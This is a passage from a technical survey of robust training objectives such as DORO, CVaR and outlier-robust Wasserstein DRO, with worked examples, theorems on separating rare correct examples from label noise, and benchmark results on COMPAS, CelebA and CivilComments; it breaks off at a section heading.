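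In their example, the clean points follow a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, and the outliers are all at a single point at distance √d from the origin. In high dimensions, nearly every clean point is also about √d from the origin, each in a different direction, so distance from the origin can't be used to identify the outliers.

Suppose d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1. The outliers are 31.6 from the true center and pull the ordinary mean 3.16 toward them. An outlier's squared distance from that mean is 810, while a typical clean point's is about 1,010, with a standard deviation of about 45. The outliers therefore look like the best-fitted points in the data. DORO drops the worst-fitted 10%, all of them clean, and the mean of the remaining points is about 3.5 from the true center, slightly farther than the ordinary mean.

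Li and colleagues suggest that further steps may move the estimate closer to the outliers. With these numbers, the estimate stops near 3.5 because outliers never make up more than a ninth of the points that DORO keeps. The failure is still serious because the error grows with √d, while good robust estimators keep it on the order of √ε in any number of dimensions.

They present the example as a weakness of the algorithm, but the objective has the same weakness. The DORO risk is about 990 at the true center and about 980 at the biased estimate, so even an exact minimizer would miss the center. The example is consistent with Theorem 5, whose guarantee is too loose to rule out this failure. For this loss σ is roughly equal to d, so with k = 1 the theorem allows an excess loss of about 670, while the actual excess is only about 12.

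Their remaining objection is that DORO guarantees a worse error rate than established methods achieve. DORO's theorems make assumptions about the losses, whereas robust statistics usually makes them about the data. When the loss is squared distance, a finite second moment of the loss amounts to a finite fourth moment of the data. Theorem 5 then guarantees an excess loss on the order of √ε. The excess loss is the squared error of the estimate, so the error is on the order of ε^(1/4). Established methods achieve ε^(3/4) under a comparable condition. At ε = 1%, these rates are 0.32 and 0.03, ignoring constants.

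This is compatible with Theorem 6, which concerns the worst case over all problems with a given moment. Mean estimation is easier than that worst case because a method can use the points' locations as well as their losses.

For label noise, the closest counterpart to this example is a consistent error, such as one annotator marking every comment in a certain dialect as toxic. A model that learns this pattern has low loss on the wrong labels, so DORO keeps them. Trimming by loss works best on scattered errors that the model has not learned.

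### Interval CVaR and ranked losses

Statisticians trimmed large losses long before DORO. Peter Rousseeuw's least trimmed squares, from 1984, fits a line to the share of the data with the smallest squared errors. Interval CVaR, which Liu and Pang proposed in 2022, generalizes both this method and CVaR. It discards a share ε of the highest losses and a share b of the lowest, and averages the rest:

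(1/(1 − ε − b)) · ∫ from b to 1 − ε of Q(u) du

Q(u) is the u-quantile of the losses, the level that a share u of them do not exceed. Setting b = 0 gives an ordinary trimmed average, setting ε = 0 gives CVaR, and setting both to zero gives ERM. Setting b = (1 − α)(1 − ε) gives the band that CVaR-DORO averages, so the two objectives are the same.

On a finite dataset, the band is the sum of the k highest losses minus the sum of the m highest. In the ten-example case with m = 1 and k = 2, it is 6.91 − 4.61 = 2.30, the loss of the rare comment. Both sums are convex if the individual losses are, but their difference is not. Algorithms for such problems replace the subtracted sum with a straight-line approximation at the current model, solve the resulting convex problem, and repeat. They can stop at a point that is not the overall minimum.

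You and Liu (2026), in *Quantification of Tail-trimming Effects for Interval CVaR Based Nonlinear Regression*, ask when trimming makes a regression model robust. Under their strict definition, a method is robust if a small enough change in the data distribution leads, given enough data, to only a small change in the fitted parameters. A small change in the data may move most examples slightly and a tiny share of them any distance. You and Liu prove that, under mild conditions, interval CVaR regression is robust if and only if ε > 0, whether or not it trims the low end.

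The example showing that some trimming is necessary puts a tiny share of the data at one extreme input, with an output that only a very distant parameter value can match. Every moderate parameter value has such a large error there that fitting the extreme point well lowers the objective, even though the fit gets worse everywhere else. This happens with both CVaR and ERM. When ε > 0, the objective discards the bad examples if their share is small enough.

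The proof that trimming is sufficient requires the fitted parameters to stay within a bounded region. For linear regression, this holds if the share of inputs close to any one hyperplane through the origin stays below 1 − ε. Otherwise, the trimmed data could leave some direction undetermined, and the coefficient in that direction could grow without limit.

The result covers small tail fractions, so it applies to CVaR-DORO in regression. It holds for any positive ε, even one in a million, because the definition concerns arbitrarily small changes. It therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular ε can handle a 2% noise rate. The fitted model also stays close to the model that the trimmed objective would choose on clean data, and that model has already ignored the hardest ε share of correct examples.

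You and Liu also bound the error at a fixed noise rate, for squared loss and an adversary who inspects the data before replacing a share ε₀ of it. With plenty of data, the distance between the fitted and true parameters is at most on the order of

σA · √ε₀ + σ_k · ε₀^(1/2 − 1/k)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the random noise in the outputs, σ_k is the corresponding quantity for the noise's k-th moment, with k > 2, and A measures how strongly predictions respond to the parameters. For k = 4 and 1% contamination, the two powers of ε₀ are 0.10 and 0.32. Unlike an earlier analysis of trimmed linear regression, the proof does not require filtering out unusual inputs beforehand, and it extends to several kinds of nonlinear regression.

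However, the guarantee in effect covers only lightly trimmed average-loss training. The fraction trimmed from the top must exceed ε₀ by a margin, and the total trimmed from both ends can be at most a small multiple of ε₀ when there is plenty of data. The bound therefore does not cover CVaR with α = 0.05, which discards the 95% of the data with the lowest losses. For linear regression on q standardized, uncorrelated inputs, the contamination that the theorem tolerates also shrinks at least as fast as 1/q².

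### Minimizing over reweightings, with and without groups

Another way to reach a trimmed average is to turn the DRO game around, so that the sampler helps the learner:

min over θ of min over q of Σᵢ qᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

If no weight may exceed 1/((1 − ε)n), the sampler spreads the weight evenly over the 1 − ε share of examples with the lowest losses. Replacing the cap with a KL penalty gives an exponential tilt with a negative t. Both versions remove the emphasis on hard cases. With ε = 0.1, the rare comment in the ten-example table gets 11% of the weight, barely more than the 10% it gets under ERM. With a tilt of t = −1, it gets 1.4%.

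Li, Beirami and colleagues, whose work on tilted losses appeared earlier, restore the emphasis by using two tilts at once. A negative tilt s inside each group suppresses outliers, and a positive tilt t across groups favors the group that does worst:

R_g = (1/s) · log( (1/n_g) · Σ_{i in g} e^(sℓᵢ) ), with s < 0

objective = (1/t) · log( Σ_g (n_g/n) · e^(tR_g) ), with t > 0

R_g is the tilted loss of group g, and n_g is the number of examples in it. Suppose someone has recorded which of the ten comments mention religion, so that the rare comment forms one group and the other nine form another. With s = −1, t = 1 and cross-entropy loss, each example's weight inside its group is proportional to the probability the model gives its label. The thank-you note receives 0.01 out of a total of 7.21, or 0.14% of its group's weight. The positive tilt t then gives the rare comment's group 47% of the total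 weight.

The table compares these weights with the weights after the rare comment and the mislabeled comment swap losses. The tail fraction is 0.2 and the trim fraction is 0.1 wherever they apply.

| Objective | Rare correct example | Mislabeled example | Rare correct example, losses swapped | Mislabeled example, losses swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Trimmed average | 11% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
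| Single tilt, t = −1 | 1.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| CVaR-DORO | 56% | 0% | 0% | 56% |
| Two-level tilt, s = −1 and t = 1 | 47% | 0.1% | 90% | 0.1% |

Only the two-level tilt favors the rare comment in both cases, because it uses group labels, which contain information that the losses do not. Its advantage also depends on where the label errors lie. If they are concentrated in the small group, the model may fit them better than it fits the correct labels, and the negative tilt then suppresses the correctly labeled examples.

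### Medians of block averages

Mulumudi and colleagues instead protect CVaR with an estimator that combines truncation and a median of means. Truncation caps very large losses. A median of means splits the data randomly into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages, so a few badly contaminated blocks have little effect. They apply the estimator to the CVaR formula that contains the threshold τ, which makes the estimates of θ and τ jointly robust.

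Their guarantee covers heavy-tailed losses and an adversary who chooses the corruptions without seeing the sample. Part of the excess CVaR shrinks as the dataset grows, but the rest depends on the contamination, and no method can remove it.

Truncation alone would do little to limit the effect of wrong labels. In a simpler version without the median, the cap is (Mn)^(1/(1+λ)), where M and λ describe the tail of the losses as before. With M = 1, λ close to 1 and 10,000 examples, the cap is about 100. A mislabeled example with a cross-entropy loss of 4.6 is far below that, so its loss would not be truncated.

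The median gives stronger protection but needs many blocks. Suppose 1% of 10,000 examples are bad. In the worst case, each lands in a different block, so the median is safe only with more than 200 blocks, which leaves fewer than 50 examples in each. At α = 0.05, only two or three examples per block lie in the tail. A correctly labeled group that makes up 1% of the data would appear in only about 39% of those blocks, so the median would mostly reflect blocks with no examples from that group.

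Optimization is also hard for models with many parameters. Which block supplies the median depends on θ, and the median of several convex functions is generally not convex. The estimator is therefore more useful as evidence of what is statistically possible than as a way to train large networks.

### The dispute over outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO

Wasserstein DRO changes the examples themselves, whereas the DRO methods so far change their weights. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the lowest average cost of moving examples to turn one distribution into the other, where the cost depends on how far each example moves. The learner minimizes the expected loss under the worst distribution within distance ρ of the data.

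A few distant outliers can distort this distance badly. In 2023 Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee proposed a version that first allows an ε share of the data to change arbitrarily:

min over θ of max over Q of E_Q[ℓ(θ)], where some P′ within total variation distance ε of P_train lies within Wasserstein distance ρ of Q

They argued that the maximum is an upper bound on the test loss under two conditions. If an adversary has corrupted at most an ε share of the training data, the clean distribution is one of the candidates for P′. If the test distribution is also within ρ of the clean one, it is one of the candidates for Q. They also proved that their error bounds are the best possible for the problem as they pose it, and they derived a convex form that can be solved efficiently.

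Li and colleagues object that covering the right distribution is different from ignoring the wrong examples. They set ρ to zero, so that no distribution shift remains and only the outlier problem is left. The inner maximum then equals

(1 − ε) · CVaR_{1−ε} + ε · (the largest possible loss)

where CVaR_{1−ε} is the average over the worst 1 − ε of the training examples. The formula discards the best-fitted examples and keeps the outliers, the opposite of a trimmed average. For the version that a computer can solve, they show that the limit is CVaR_{1−ε} alone, provided the user also has no information about how spread out the clean data are.

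The connection with CVaR does little harm because the tail fraction is 1 − ε, which is close to one. The limit doesn't protect against outliers, but it barely increases their weight. At ε = 0.1, the mislabeled comment in the ten-example table would get 11% of the weight in the solvable version, compared with 10% under ERM and 50% under CVaR with α = 0.2.

The assumption about spread also matters. Nietert and colleagues' solvable version limits how far the distributions Q may lie, on average, from a chosen center. This discourages keeping distant outliers, an effect that disappears in the limiting case the critics study. The defense works well for points with extreme values but helps less with label noise, because a thank-you note with the wrong label is otherwise an ordinary comment.

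Li and colleagues note that the error bounds of the 2023 method grow with the number of dimensions. Nietert and colleagues proved that some dependence on dimension is unavoidable in their general setting, but they removed part of it for losses that depend on only a few features of the data.

Another objection to the 2023 objective also applies to ordinary Wasserstein DRO. Both objectives are infinite for mean estimation with squared distance when the transport cost is proportional to the distance moved. The adversary can use its whole budget ρ to move a share ρ/R of the data a distance R. This adds about (ρ/R) · R² = ρR to the average loss, which grows without limit as R increases. Li and colleagues exclude squared loss from their own method for the same reason.

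Much of the disagreement is about which problem the method should solve. Li and colleagues think the 2023 version best describes the case where the training data is clean but the test distribution may contain outliers. When the training data is corrupted, they argue that a method should first recover the clean distribution as well as it can, then guard against distribution shift.

### Robust averages in place of trimmed losses

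The method that Li and colleagues propose follows this order. It applies to linear models with a convex loss whose slope never exceeds some limit ζ, such as the logistic, hinge and absolute losses. If only the inputs may shift, earlier work had already shown that the worst case over a Wasserstein distance ρ has a simple form:

average loss on clean data + ρζ · ‖θ‖

The shift becomes a penalty on the size of the parameters. The remaining task is to minimize the average clean loss when some of the data are corrupt. For a linear model, the gradient of that loss is the average of the inputs, each multiplied by the slope of its loss. The algorithm needs a good estimate of this average, so it again has to solve a mean estimation problem.

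To estimate it, the algorithm looks for directions in which the points vary too much:

1. Give every point equal weight, then compute the weighted mean and covariance.
2. Find the direction in which the points vary most.
3. Reduce the weights of the points that lie farthest from the mean along that direction.
4. Repeat until the total weight falls below 1 − 2ε, and return the last mean.

This procedure succeeds on the example where DORO fails. With 1,000 dimensions and 10% outliers, the variance is about 91 in the direction of the outliers and 0.9 in every other direction. The outliers stand out in the covariance because they all lie in the same direction, even though none has an unusual loss or length.

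Li and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the worst-case loss of the fitted model exceeds the best possible by at most O(σζ‖θ*‖√ε), where σ² bounds the variance of the clean inputs in any direction and θ* is the best model. The number of examples required grows roughly as d/ε, and the running time is polynomial. The guarantee covers the stronger contamination model described earlier, and the adversary may set labels arbitrarily. The limit ζ bounds how much a wrong label can change the slope of an example's loss.

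The theory does not cover neural networks, squared loss, or the kind of shift that CVaR and DORO address. The objective is an average loss plus a penalty, so the method protects against small changes to the inputs but cannot raise the weight of a neglected group. Li and colleagues leave nonconvex losses and other kinds of distribution shift to future work.

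## Theory: when rare harmful examples and wrong labels look the same

In the ten-example case, DORO dropped the mislabeled thank-you note when that note had the highest loss, and dropped the rare comment when the two losses were swapped. A better formula cannot always prevent mistakes like dropping the rare comment, because some datasets can be explained in two ways. An odd cluster of examples may be real or an error, and the right model depends on which is true.

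### Two explanations for the same data

Suppose a messaging company trains a classifier to flag harmful messages, and the training set contains a small cluster of messages that look like recipe tips, all labeled "harmful". The labels might be correct because drug dealers use the recipes as a code. Or the messages might be ordinary recipe tips that an annotator mislabeled after misreading the instructions. The messages and labels would be identical in both cases.

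The dataset is the same in both worlds, so a training method produces the same model in both, or each possible model with the same probability if it uses random numbers. A model that flags the recipes is wrong in the second world, and one that ignores them is wrong in the first. Statisticians call the question of which world produced the data unidentifiable. A larger network would not help, and neither would more data of the same kind, because new recipes would come with the same labels.

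The argument applies only to methods that use no information beyond the training set. A language model pretrained on text about drug slang has outside information, which may favor one explanation over the other.

Zhai and colleagues use two such worlds to prove Theorem 6, which states that DORO's error rates are the best possible. In their construction, a method must choose between two models. Suppose the contamination is 1%, the tail fraction α is 0.05, and the losses have a root mean square of at most 1. Model A has a loss of 10 on 1% of the training data and 0 on the rest. Model B has a loss of 1 on every example.

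| | CVaR on clean data if the 1% is real | CVaR on clean data if the 1% is an error |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 0 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 |

Both columns are consistent with Huber's contamination model. In the first, the contaminating examples happen to follow the same distribution as the clean ones, so they do no harm.

Plain CVaR training picks model B, which is right if the 1% is real, while DORO with ε = 0.01 discards the 1% and picks model A, which is right if the 1% is an error. When either method picks the wrong model, its CVaR is 1 higher than it would have been with the other model. Choosing between the models with a fair coin toss gives an average excess of 0.5 in both cases, and any other odds would raise the average excess above 0.5 in one of them.

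### Groups no larger than the trim fraction

DORO discards an entire rare group if the group makes up no more than an ε share of the data and its examples have the highest losses. The group's average loss could then double without changing the DORO risk.

This exclusion can perpetuate itself. DORO restores a dropped example if its loss falls, but the loss on a group with no weight falls only if training on other examples also helps that group. This may not happen for a group that goes against the majority pattern.

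DORO keeps some examples from a group somewhat larger than ε, though perhaps not many. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training images in CelebA. At ε = 0.005, DORO could drop up to 59% of them, and at ε = 0.01 it could drop them all. In practice it should keep many, since even an ERM model classifies nearly half of blond men correctly.

### Theorem 7 with CelebA's figures

Theorem 7 in the DORO paper is meant to extend CVaR's upper bound on group losses to contaminated data:

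R_max(θ; P) ≤ max { 3 · CVaR_{α,ε}(θ; P_train), (3σ/α) · √(ε/(1 − ε)) }

R_max is the highest average loss of any predefined group on clean data, and α is now the smallest group's share. The root mean square of the losses must be at most σ for every model, and ε must be at least the true noise rate.

By the argument behind Theorem 5, a model's clean CVaR and its DORO risk differ by at most (2σ/α)√(ε/(1 − ε)). If the worst group's loss is above the second term in the theorem, this difference is less than two-thirds of the clean CVaR. The DORO risk is then at least a third of the clean CVaR, and so at least a third of the worst group's loss.

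For CelebA, Zhai and colleagues put the smallest group at about 0.008 of the data. They suspect a noise rate of about 0.005, because DORO's worst-group accuracy peaked at that trim fraction. With these figures, the second term is 3 × 0.071/0.008, or about 27σ. The guarantee never drops below this value, however low the DORO risk falls.

That is weaker than what the theorem already assumes, since the root mean square condition alone limits the group's average loss to σ/√α, or about 11σ. The second term improves on this only if ε is less than about a ninth of the smallest group's share. On CelebA, that means trimming less than 0.09% of the data. If the noise rate is 0.5%, the smallest group must make up at least 4.5% of the data.

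A sharper proof would not help much. Suppose a model has zero loss except on 0.5% of the images, all in the smallest group, where its loss is 14.1σ. Its root mean square loss is then σ, which the theorem allows. DORO discards those images, so its risk is zero, but the group's average loss is 8.8σ. Zhai and colleagues found that DORO improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA, but Theorem 7 cannot explain the improvement.

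### An example with 100,000 messages

Suppose the messaging company has 100,000 training messages, of which 1,000 have flipped labels and another 500 are rare harmful messages with correct labels. The company trains on the 2% with the highest losses, then tries trimming the top 1% before training. Suppose the flipped and rare messages in the tail have similar losses, higher than those of the ordinary messages there.

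| | Flipped labels | Rare harmful cases | Ordinary messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 1,000 | 500 | 98,500 | 100,000 |
| Worst 2% | 900 | 400 | 700 | 2,000 |
| Removed by trimming 1% | 692 | 308 | 0 | 1,000 |
| New tail (worst 2% of the remainder) | 208 | 92 | 1,680 | 1,980 |

Trimming cuts the share of flipped labels in the tail from 45% to 11%, as intended, but it also cuts the share of rare cases from 20% to about 5%. That is still nine times their share under ERM, although only 92 of the 500 rare cases now influence training. The ratio of flipped labels to rare cases stays at about 2.25 to 1 because trimming by loss removes both at the same rate.

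Whether to keep these messages depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which can't be determined from the losses. Keeping all 1,300 means learning from 400 true cases and 900 false ones. This is worthwhile only if the benefit of learning a true case is more than 2.25 times the harm of learning a false one. If missing a threat is ten times as bad as flagging a harmless message, the company should probably keep them, but if the two mistakes are equally bad, it should drop them.

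If benefits and harms simply add up, dropping 1,000 of the 1,300 is never the best choice. Above the 2.25 threshold the company should keep all 1,300, and below it the company should drop them all. A partial trim makes more sense if the first few examples of a rare harm teach the model most of what it needs.

The company would not know the 2.25 figure in advance but could estimate it by having experts check a random sample of the tail. A sample of 200 would contain about 90 flipped labels and 40 rare cases. Checking all 2,000 messages would identify the 400 rare cases and correct 900 labels, lowering the noise rate of the whole dataset from 1% to 0.1%. At a minute per message, this would take about 33 hours. Even if the experts were wrong 5% of the time, they would leave about 100 wrong labels in the tail instead of 900.

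### One-off examples in long-tailed data

Discarding rare examples can also lower average accuracy. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argues that a model must often fit examples that look like outliers in order to do well on typical data.

His theory treats a dataset of n examples as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as birds of different species photographed from different angles. The learner does not know how common each subpopulation is, and may be unable to predict its label without seeing an example from it. Some subpopulations appear in the dataset exactly once. From that one example, the learner cannot tell whether the subpopulation has a frequency of around 1/n, which is common enough to be worth learning, or is so rare that the model will probably never see it again.

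Feldman shows that each one-off example the model gets wrong adds, on average, this much to its error:

c = E[p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here p is the frequency of a subpopulation, and the averages are over the frequencies it might have. The ratio c is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once.

Feldman gives a numerical example using a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are one-offs, and c is about 0.47/n. Getting all the one-offs wrong would add about 8 percentage points to the error. With ten equally common classes, a model that guesses on the one-offs would get nine-tenths of them wrong, which would add about 7 points. The best possible error in this setting is about 15%.

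Another of his examples shows that the extra error comes from not knowing how common each subpopulation is. Half the data comes from subpopulations with frequency 1/n and half from subpopulations with frequency 1/n². About 27% of the one-off examples then belong to the more common kind. A learner that fits only half the dataset has an error more than 13 percentage points above the best achievable. A learner that knew the true frequencies could ignore every example of the rarer kind and add at most 1/n to its error.

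Feldman extends the result to noisy labels by multiplying the added error from not fitting a one-off example by a margin, which is the probability that the recorded label is correct minus the probability of the most likely other label. He expects this margin to be large on standard benchmarks, where noise rates are low. Among the 1,300 suspicious messages, the recorded label is correct only 31% of the time, so the margin is negative. If all mistakes are equally bad, Feldman's reasoning supports dropping those messages. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), also cautions that memorizing errors may hurt a model when the noise rate is high.

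Feldman and Zhang, in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. They trained 4,000 networks on random 70% subsets of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. For each training image, they compared how often networks trained with and without it predicted its label. For 18,099 of the 50,000 images, including the image raised this rate by more than 25 percentage points, which they treated as significant memorization. The images with the largest increases were a mix of unusual, ambiguous and mislabeled ones.

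Feldman and Zhang then found 964 memorized training images that each raised accuracy on at least one test image by at least 15 points. Removing these lowered test accuracy by 2.46 points, about as much as removing 11,000 random images. Part of the benefit is an artifact, because CIFAR-100 contains near-duplicates and photographs from the same series. Such pairs accounted for almost all of the effects above 40 points, but more than 80% of the effects were smaller.

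The survey *SoK* (2023) draws the same distinction between useful rare examples and mislabeled ones. Both strongly affect the model's predictions on themselves, but only the useful ones strongly improve its predictions on other examples. Measuring that improvement requires a test set with trustworthy labels that is large enough to include the rare kind.

### Impossibility results for fair learning

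An adversary can deliberately make two data distributions indistinguishable. *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) studies a setting in which each training example falls under an adversary's control with probability ε₀. The adversary can replace those examples with anything but cannot choose which ones it controls.

They first consider demographic parity, which requires a classifier to give positive predictions at the same rate in two groups. For some sets of classifiers, whatever method the learner uses, there is a data distribution and an adversary for which the following holds with probability at least one half. The gap between the two rates on clean data exceeds that of the best classifier by at least

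min { ε₀ / (2P₀(1 − P₀)(1 − ε₀)), 1 }

where P₀ is the minority group's share of the data. The chosen classifier is also less accurate than the best one. With 1% corruption, the excess gap is at least 3 percentage points if the minority makes up 20% of the data, 11 points at 5%, and 51 points at 1%. At 0.5%, it reaches 100 points, the maximum.

The proof compares two possible worlds, each with two rare kinds of input. In one world, the first kind comes from the minority group with a positive label, and the second comes from the majority with a negative label. In the other world, the groups and labels are swapped. For each input, the adversary adds the version from the other world until both versions are equally common. The two worlds then produce identical data but require different classifiers, so the result holds even with unlimited data.

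Konstantinov and Lampert also show that the adversary can cause a gap of at least ε₀/(2P₀), up to the same maximum, while the classifier remains as accurate as possible, so checking average accuracy would not reveal the gap.

They prove similar results for equal opportunity, which compares the groups' true positive rates. The relevant share is then the fraction of all examples that are positive and come from the minority group, which may be much smaller than the group's overall share. In the messaging example, these examples would be harmful messages in a minority dialect.

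The theorems show only that hard cases exist. The adversary can also change inputs and group membership, whereas ordinary labeling errors change only labels. With enough data, two algorithms that Konstantinov and Lampert analyze match the limits up to a constant factor, so fair learning is still possible when the noise rate is far below the minority's share.

*On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2023) reaches a more optimistic conclusion for classifiers that can sometimes replace their prediction with a weighted coin toss. The accuracy lost to corruption then grows only in proportion to ε₀ for demographic parity and √ε₀ for equal opportunity. But these classifiers satisfy the fairness rule on the corrupted data, so the result does not guarantee fairness on clean data.

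The optimism also does not extend to minimax fairness, which, like group DRO, aims to minimize the error of the worst-off group. Blum and colleagues show that if a group's share of the data is comparable to the noise rate, the adversary can keep the group's error high, however small both are. For example, if a group makes up 1% of the data and the adversary controls another 1%, the adversary can add a contradictory example for nearly every real one in the group, leaving the group's labels close to an even split.

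Random errors are less damaging, but they also affect small groups more than large ones. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) flipped training labels at random and measured calibration, which is how well a model's probabilities match actual frequencies. On every dataset, calibration changed more for the smallest group than for the largest. Training methods designed for noisy labels kept the majority's calibration stable when fewer than 25% of labels were wrong, but a minority with 30% of the data remained sensitive even at low error rates.

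### Information that can break the tie

A method needs information that differs between the two cases to tell rare harmful examples from wrong labels. This information can come from more labels, trusted data, or an assumption about what real groups look like.

Repeated labels help if annotators make mistakes independently. Suppose a second annotator, who is wrong 10% of the time, labels the 1,300 suspicious messages. The new label will agree with the recorded one for about 360 of the 400 rare cases but only about 90 of the 900 flipped labels. Among the messages where the labels agree, rare cases outnumber errors by four to one. The method fails if annotators share a misunderstanding, such as not knowing that the recipes are a code.

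Expert review can catch shared misunderstandings; a drug investigator, for example, might recognize the code. Experts cost more, so it makes sense to send them only the high-loss examples, where errors and rare cases are concentrated.

**A clean reference set** is a smaller dataset with trusted labels. If learning from the suspicious examples improves predictions on this set, those examples are probably real. But the set must contain the rare harm, and a random one may not. In the messaging example, a random set of 200 has a 37% chance of containing no rare harmful cases, so the company would need a much larger set or have to search for such cases deliberately.

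**Assuming that real groups are simple to describe** requires no new labels. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) restricts the sampler to reweightings based on simple features, such as the background of a photograph. Random labeling errors share no such feature, so the sampler cannot single them out. The assumption does not help with systematic errors, because the recipe messages are equally easy to describe whether they are drug dealers' code or were mislabeled by one annotator.

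## Experiments on datasets with their original errors

Experiments on datasets with their original errors test tail-focused objectives against the mistakes annotators actually make, instead of errors added on purpose. But nobody knows which labels are wrong, or how many, so if a method does badly, it is hard to tell whether label errors caused it. Zhai and colleagues started this line of work with their experiments for the DORO paper.

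### Removing high-loss cases from COMPAS

COMPAS is a dataset for predicting whether a person will commit another crime within two years. Zhai and colleagues trained a small neural network on 5,049 cases and measured its accuracy in four overlapping groups, defined by race (white or other) and sex. CVaR and χ² DRO gave lower test accuracy than ERM, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. The losses that the two methods minimize fell steadily throughout, so the optimization itself was working.

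Zhai and colleagues suspected outliers, so they trained an ERM model, deleted the 200 training cases with the highest loss, and repeated this with a fresh model each time for five rounds in total. This removed 1,000 cases and left 4,049. Both CVaR and χ² DRO became accurate and stable on the reduced training set. They then flipped 20% of the remaining labels (about 810) at random. ERM got only slightly worse, but CVaR and χ² DRO lost much of their accuracy and became unstable again.

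The flips show that label errors can cause this behavior, but not that they did so in the original data, because nobody checked the labels of the 1,000 deleted cases. ERM classified about 69% of test cases correctly. If its training accuracy was similar, it misclassified around 1,550 training cases, and the number deleted was roughly two-thirds of that.

Many of the deleted labels were probably correct. If 10% of people with a certain record reoffend, a model that predicts exactly 10% for all of them has a loss of 2.3 on each person who does, even though every label is right. Deleting these people makes reoffending look more predictable than it is, and would make CVaR more stable even if the dataset contained no errors. Image datasets have the same problem. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 41% of the labels in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult photographs, are wrong,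 which means more than half are right.

The reduced dataset also makes the flips look unusually harmful because, with the hardest cases removed, flipped labels make up a larger share of the highest-loss examples. A more direct test would keep the hard cases and correct only the labels that a check found to be wrong.

### Results on three datasets

The main experiments compared ERM with CVaR, χ² DRO and the DORO version of each. Besides COMPAS, Zhai and colleagues used CelebA and CivilComments, with 16 groups in each. Each CelebA group combines hair color (blond or not) with one of sex, age, attractiveness, or hair texture (straight or wavy). The table gives test accuracy in percent with 95% confidence intervals, from ten training runs on COMPAS and CelebA and five on CivilComments.

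| Method | COMPAS, average | COMPAS, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.3 ± 0.2 | 68.8 ± 0.2 | 95.0 ± 0.4 | 53.9 ± 2.0 | 92.0 ± 0.2 | 64.6 ± 2.5 |
| CVaR | 68.5 ± 0.3 | 68.2 ± 0.3 | 82.8 ± 1.3 | 66.4 ± 2.3 | 89.1 ± 0.8 | 63.9 ± 4.4 |
| CVaR-DORO | 69.4 ± 0.1 | 69.1 ± 0.1 | 92.9 ± 0.5 | 72.2 ± 3.1 | 90.5 ± 0.7 | 68.0 ± 2.1 |
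| χ² DRO | 67.9 ± 0.4 | 67.3 ± 0.6 | 83.9 ± 1.4 | 67.8 ± 3.2 | 90.1 ± 0.9 | 65.6 ± 1.5 |
| χ²-DORO | 69.6 ± 0.2 | 69.2 ± 0.1 | 82.2 ± 1.2 | 68.3 ± 1.8 | 90.1 ± 1.1 | 67.2 ± 2.5 |

Trimming raised worst-group accuracy in all six comparisons between a DRO method and its DORO version. Zhai and colleagues write that it also consistently raised average accuracy, but the χ² version on CelebA is an exception.

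Some of the gains could be due to chance. If the training runs are independent, the margin of error for a difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. By this measure, the gains on COMPAS and the CVaR gain on CelebA (5.7 ± 3.9 points) are clear. The gains for χ² on CelebA (0.6 ± 3.7 points), CVaR on CivilComments (4.1 ± 4.9) and χ² on CivilComments (1.6 ± 2.9) are not clearly above zero.

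The clearest gains are sometimes small. On COMPAS, both DORO versions beat ERM by less than half a point in the worst group. On CivilComments, CVaR-DORO beats ERM by 3.4 points in the worst group, but changing how ERM is trained can shift its score by more than that. Liu and colleagues' ERM model scored seven points lower than the ERM model in this comparison.

The intervals also cover only variation between training runs, so they leave out uncertainty from the test set. The worst group in CelebA is probably blond men, and the test set contains just 180 of them, according to Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*. If so, CVaR-DORO's advantage over CVaR amounts to about ten photographs. Every run is tested on the same photographs, so more runs would not average out the effect of any wrong labels among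 them.

### The trim fraction and the tail fraction

The table compares each method at its own best settings. On CelebA these were α = 0.1 for CVaR, and α = 0.2 with ε = 0.005 for CVaR-DORO. When Zhai and colleagues ran plain CVaR at α = 0.2, its worst-group accuracy was 49.9%, below that of ERM. Trimming therefore raised worst-group accuracy by 22 points at the same α.

This effect is surprisingly large, given that DORO dropped only two of the 400 images in each training batch before choosing its tail. CVaR trained on the 80 with the highest loss. Average accuracy fell from 95.5% to 92.9%, and there would be no obvious reason for that if DORO helped only by removing wrong labels. Part of the benefit may have come from something else, such as leaving a few images unfitted throughout training. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

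Zhai and colleagues also varied ε while holding α at 0.2. As ε increased, worst-group accuracy for both DORO versions rose to a peak at ε = 0.005 and then fell, while average accuracy decreased slightly. They conjecture that the peak occurs at the true noise rate, so they estimate CelebA's at 0.5%.

The ε at which worst-group accuracy peaks is weak evidence of the noise rate. Accuracy peaks where further trimming starts to do more harm than good, and with a group as rare as blond men, a large ε would be risky whatever the noise rate. On COMPAS the best ε was 0.2, which is more simply explained by the outcome being hard to predict than by a fifth of the records being wrong.

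The best tail fraction was also far from what the theory suggests. With ε = 0.01, both DORO versions did best on CelebA at α = 0.25, about 30 times the share of blond men, the smallest group in the data. CVaR's bound on group losses is then very loose, since the average loss of blond men could be up to 29 times the CVaR. Setting α to their true share would tighten the bound, but plain CVaR would then train on only three or four images from each batch. This is probably one reason larger values worked better.

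### Instability during training

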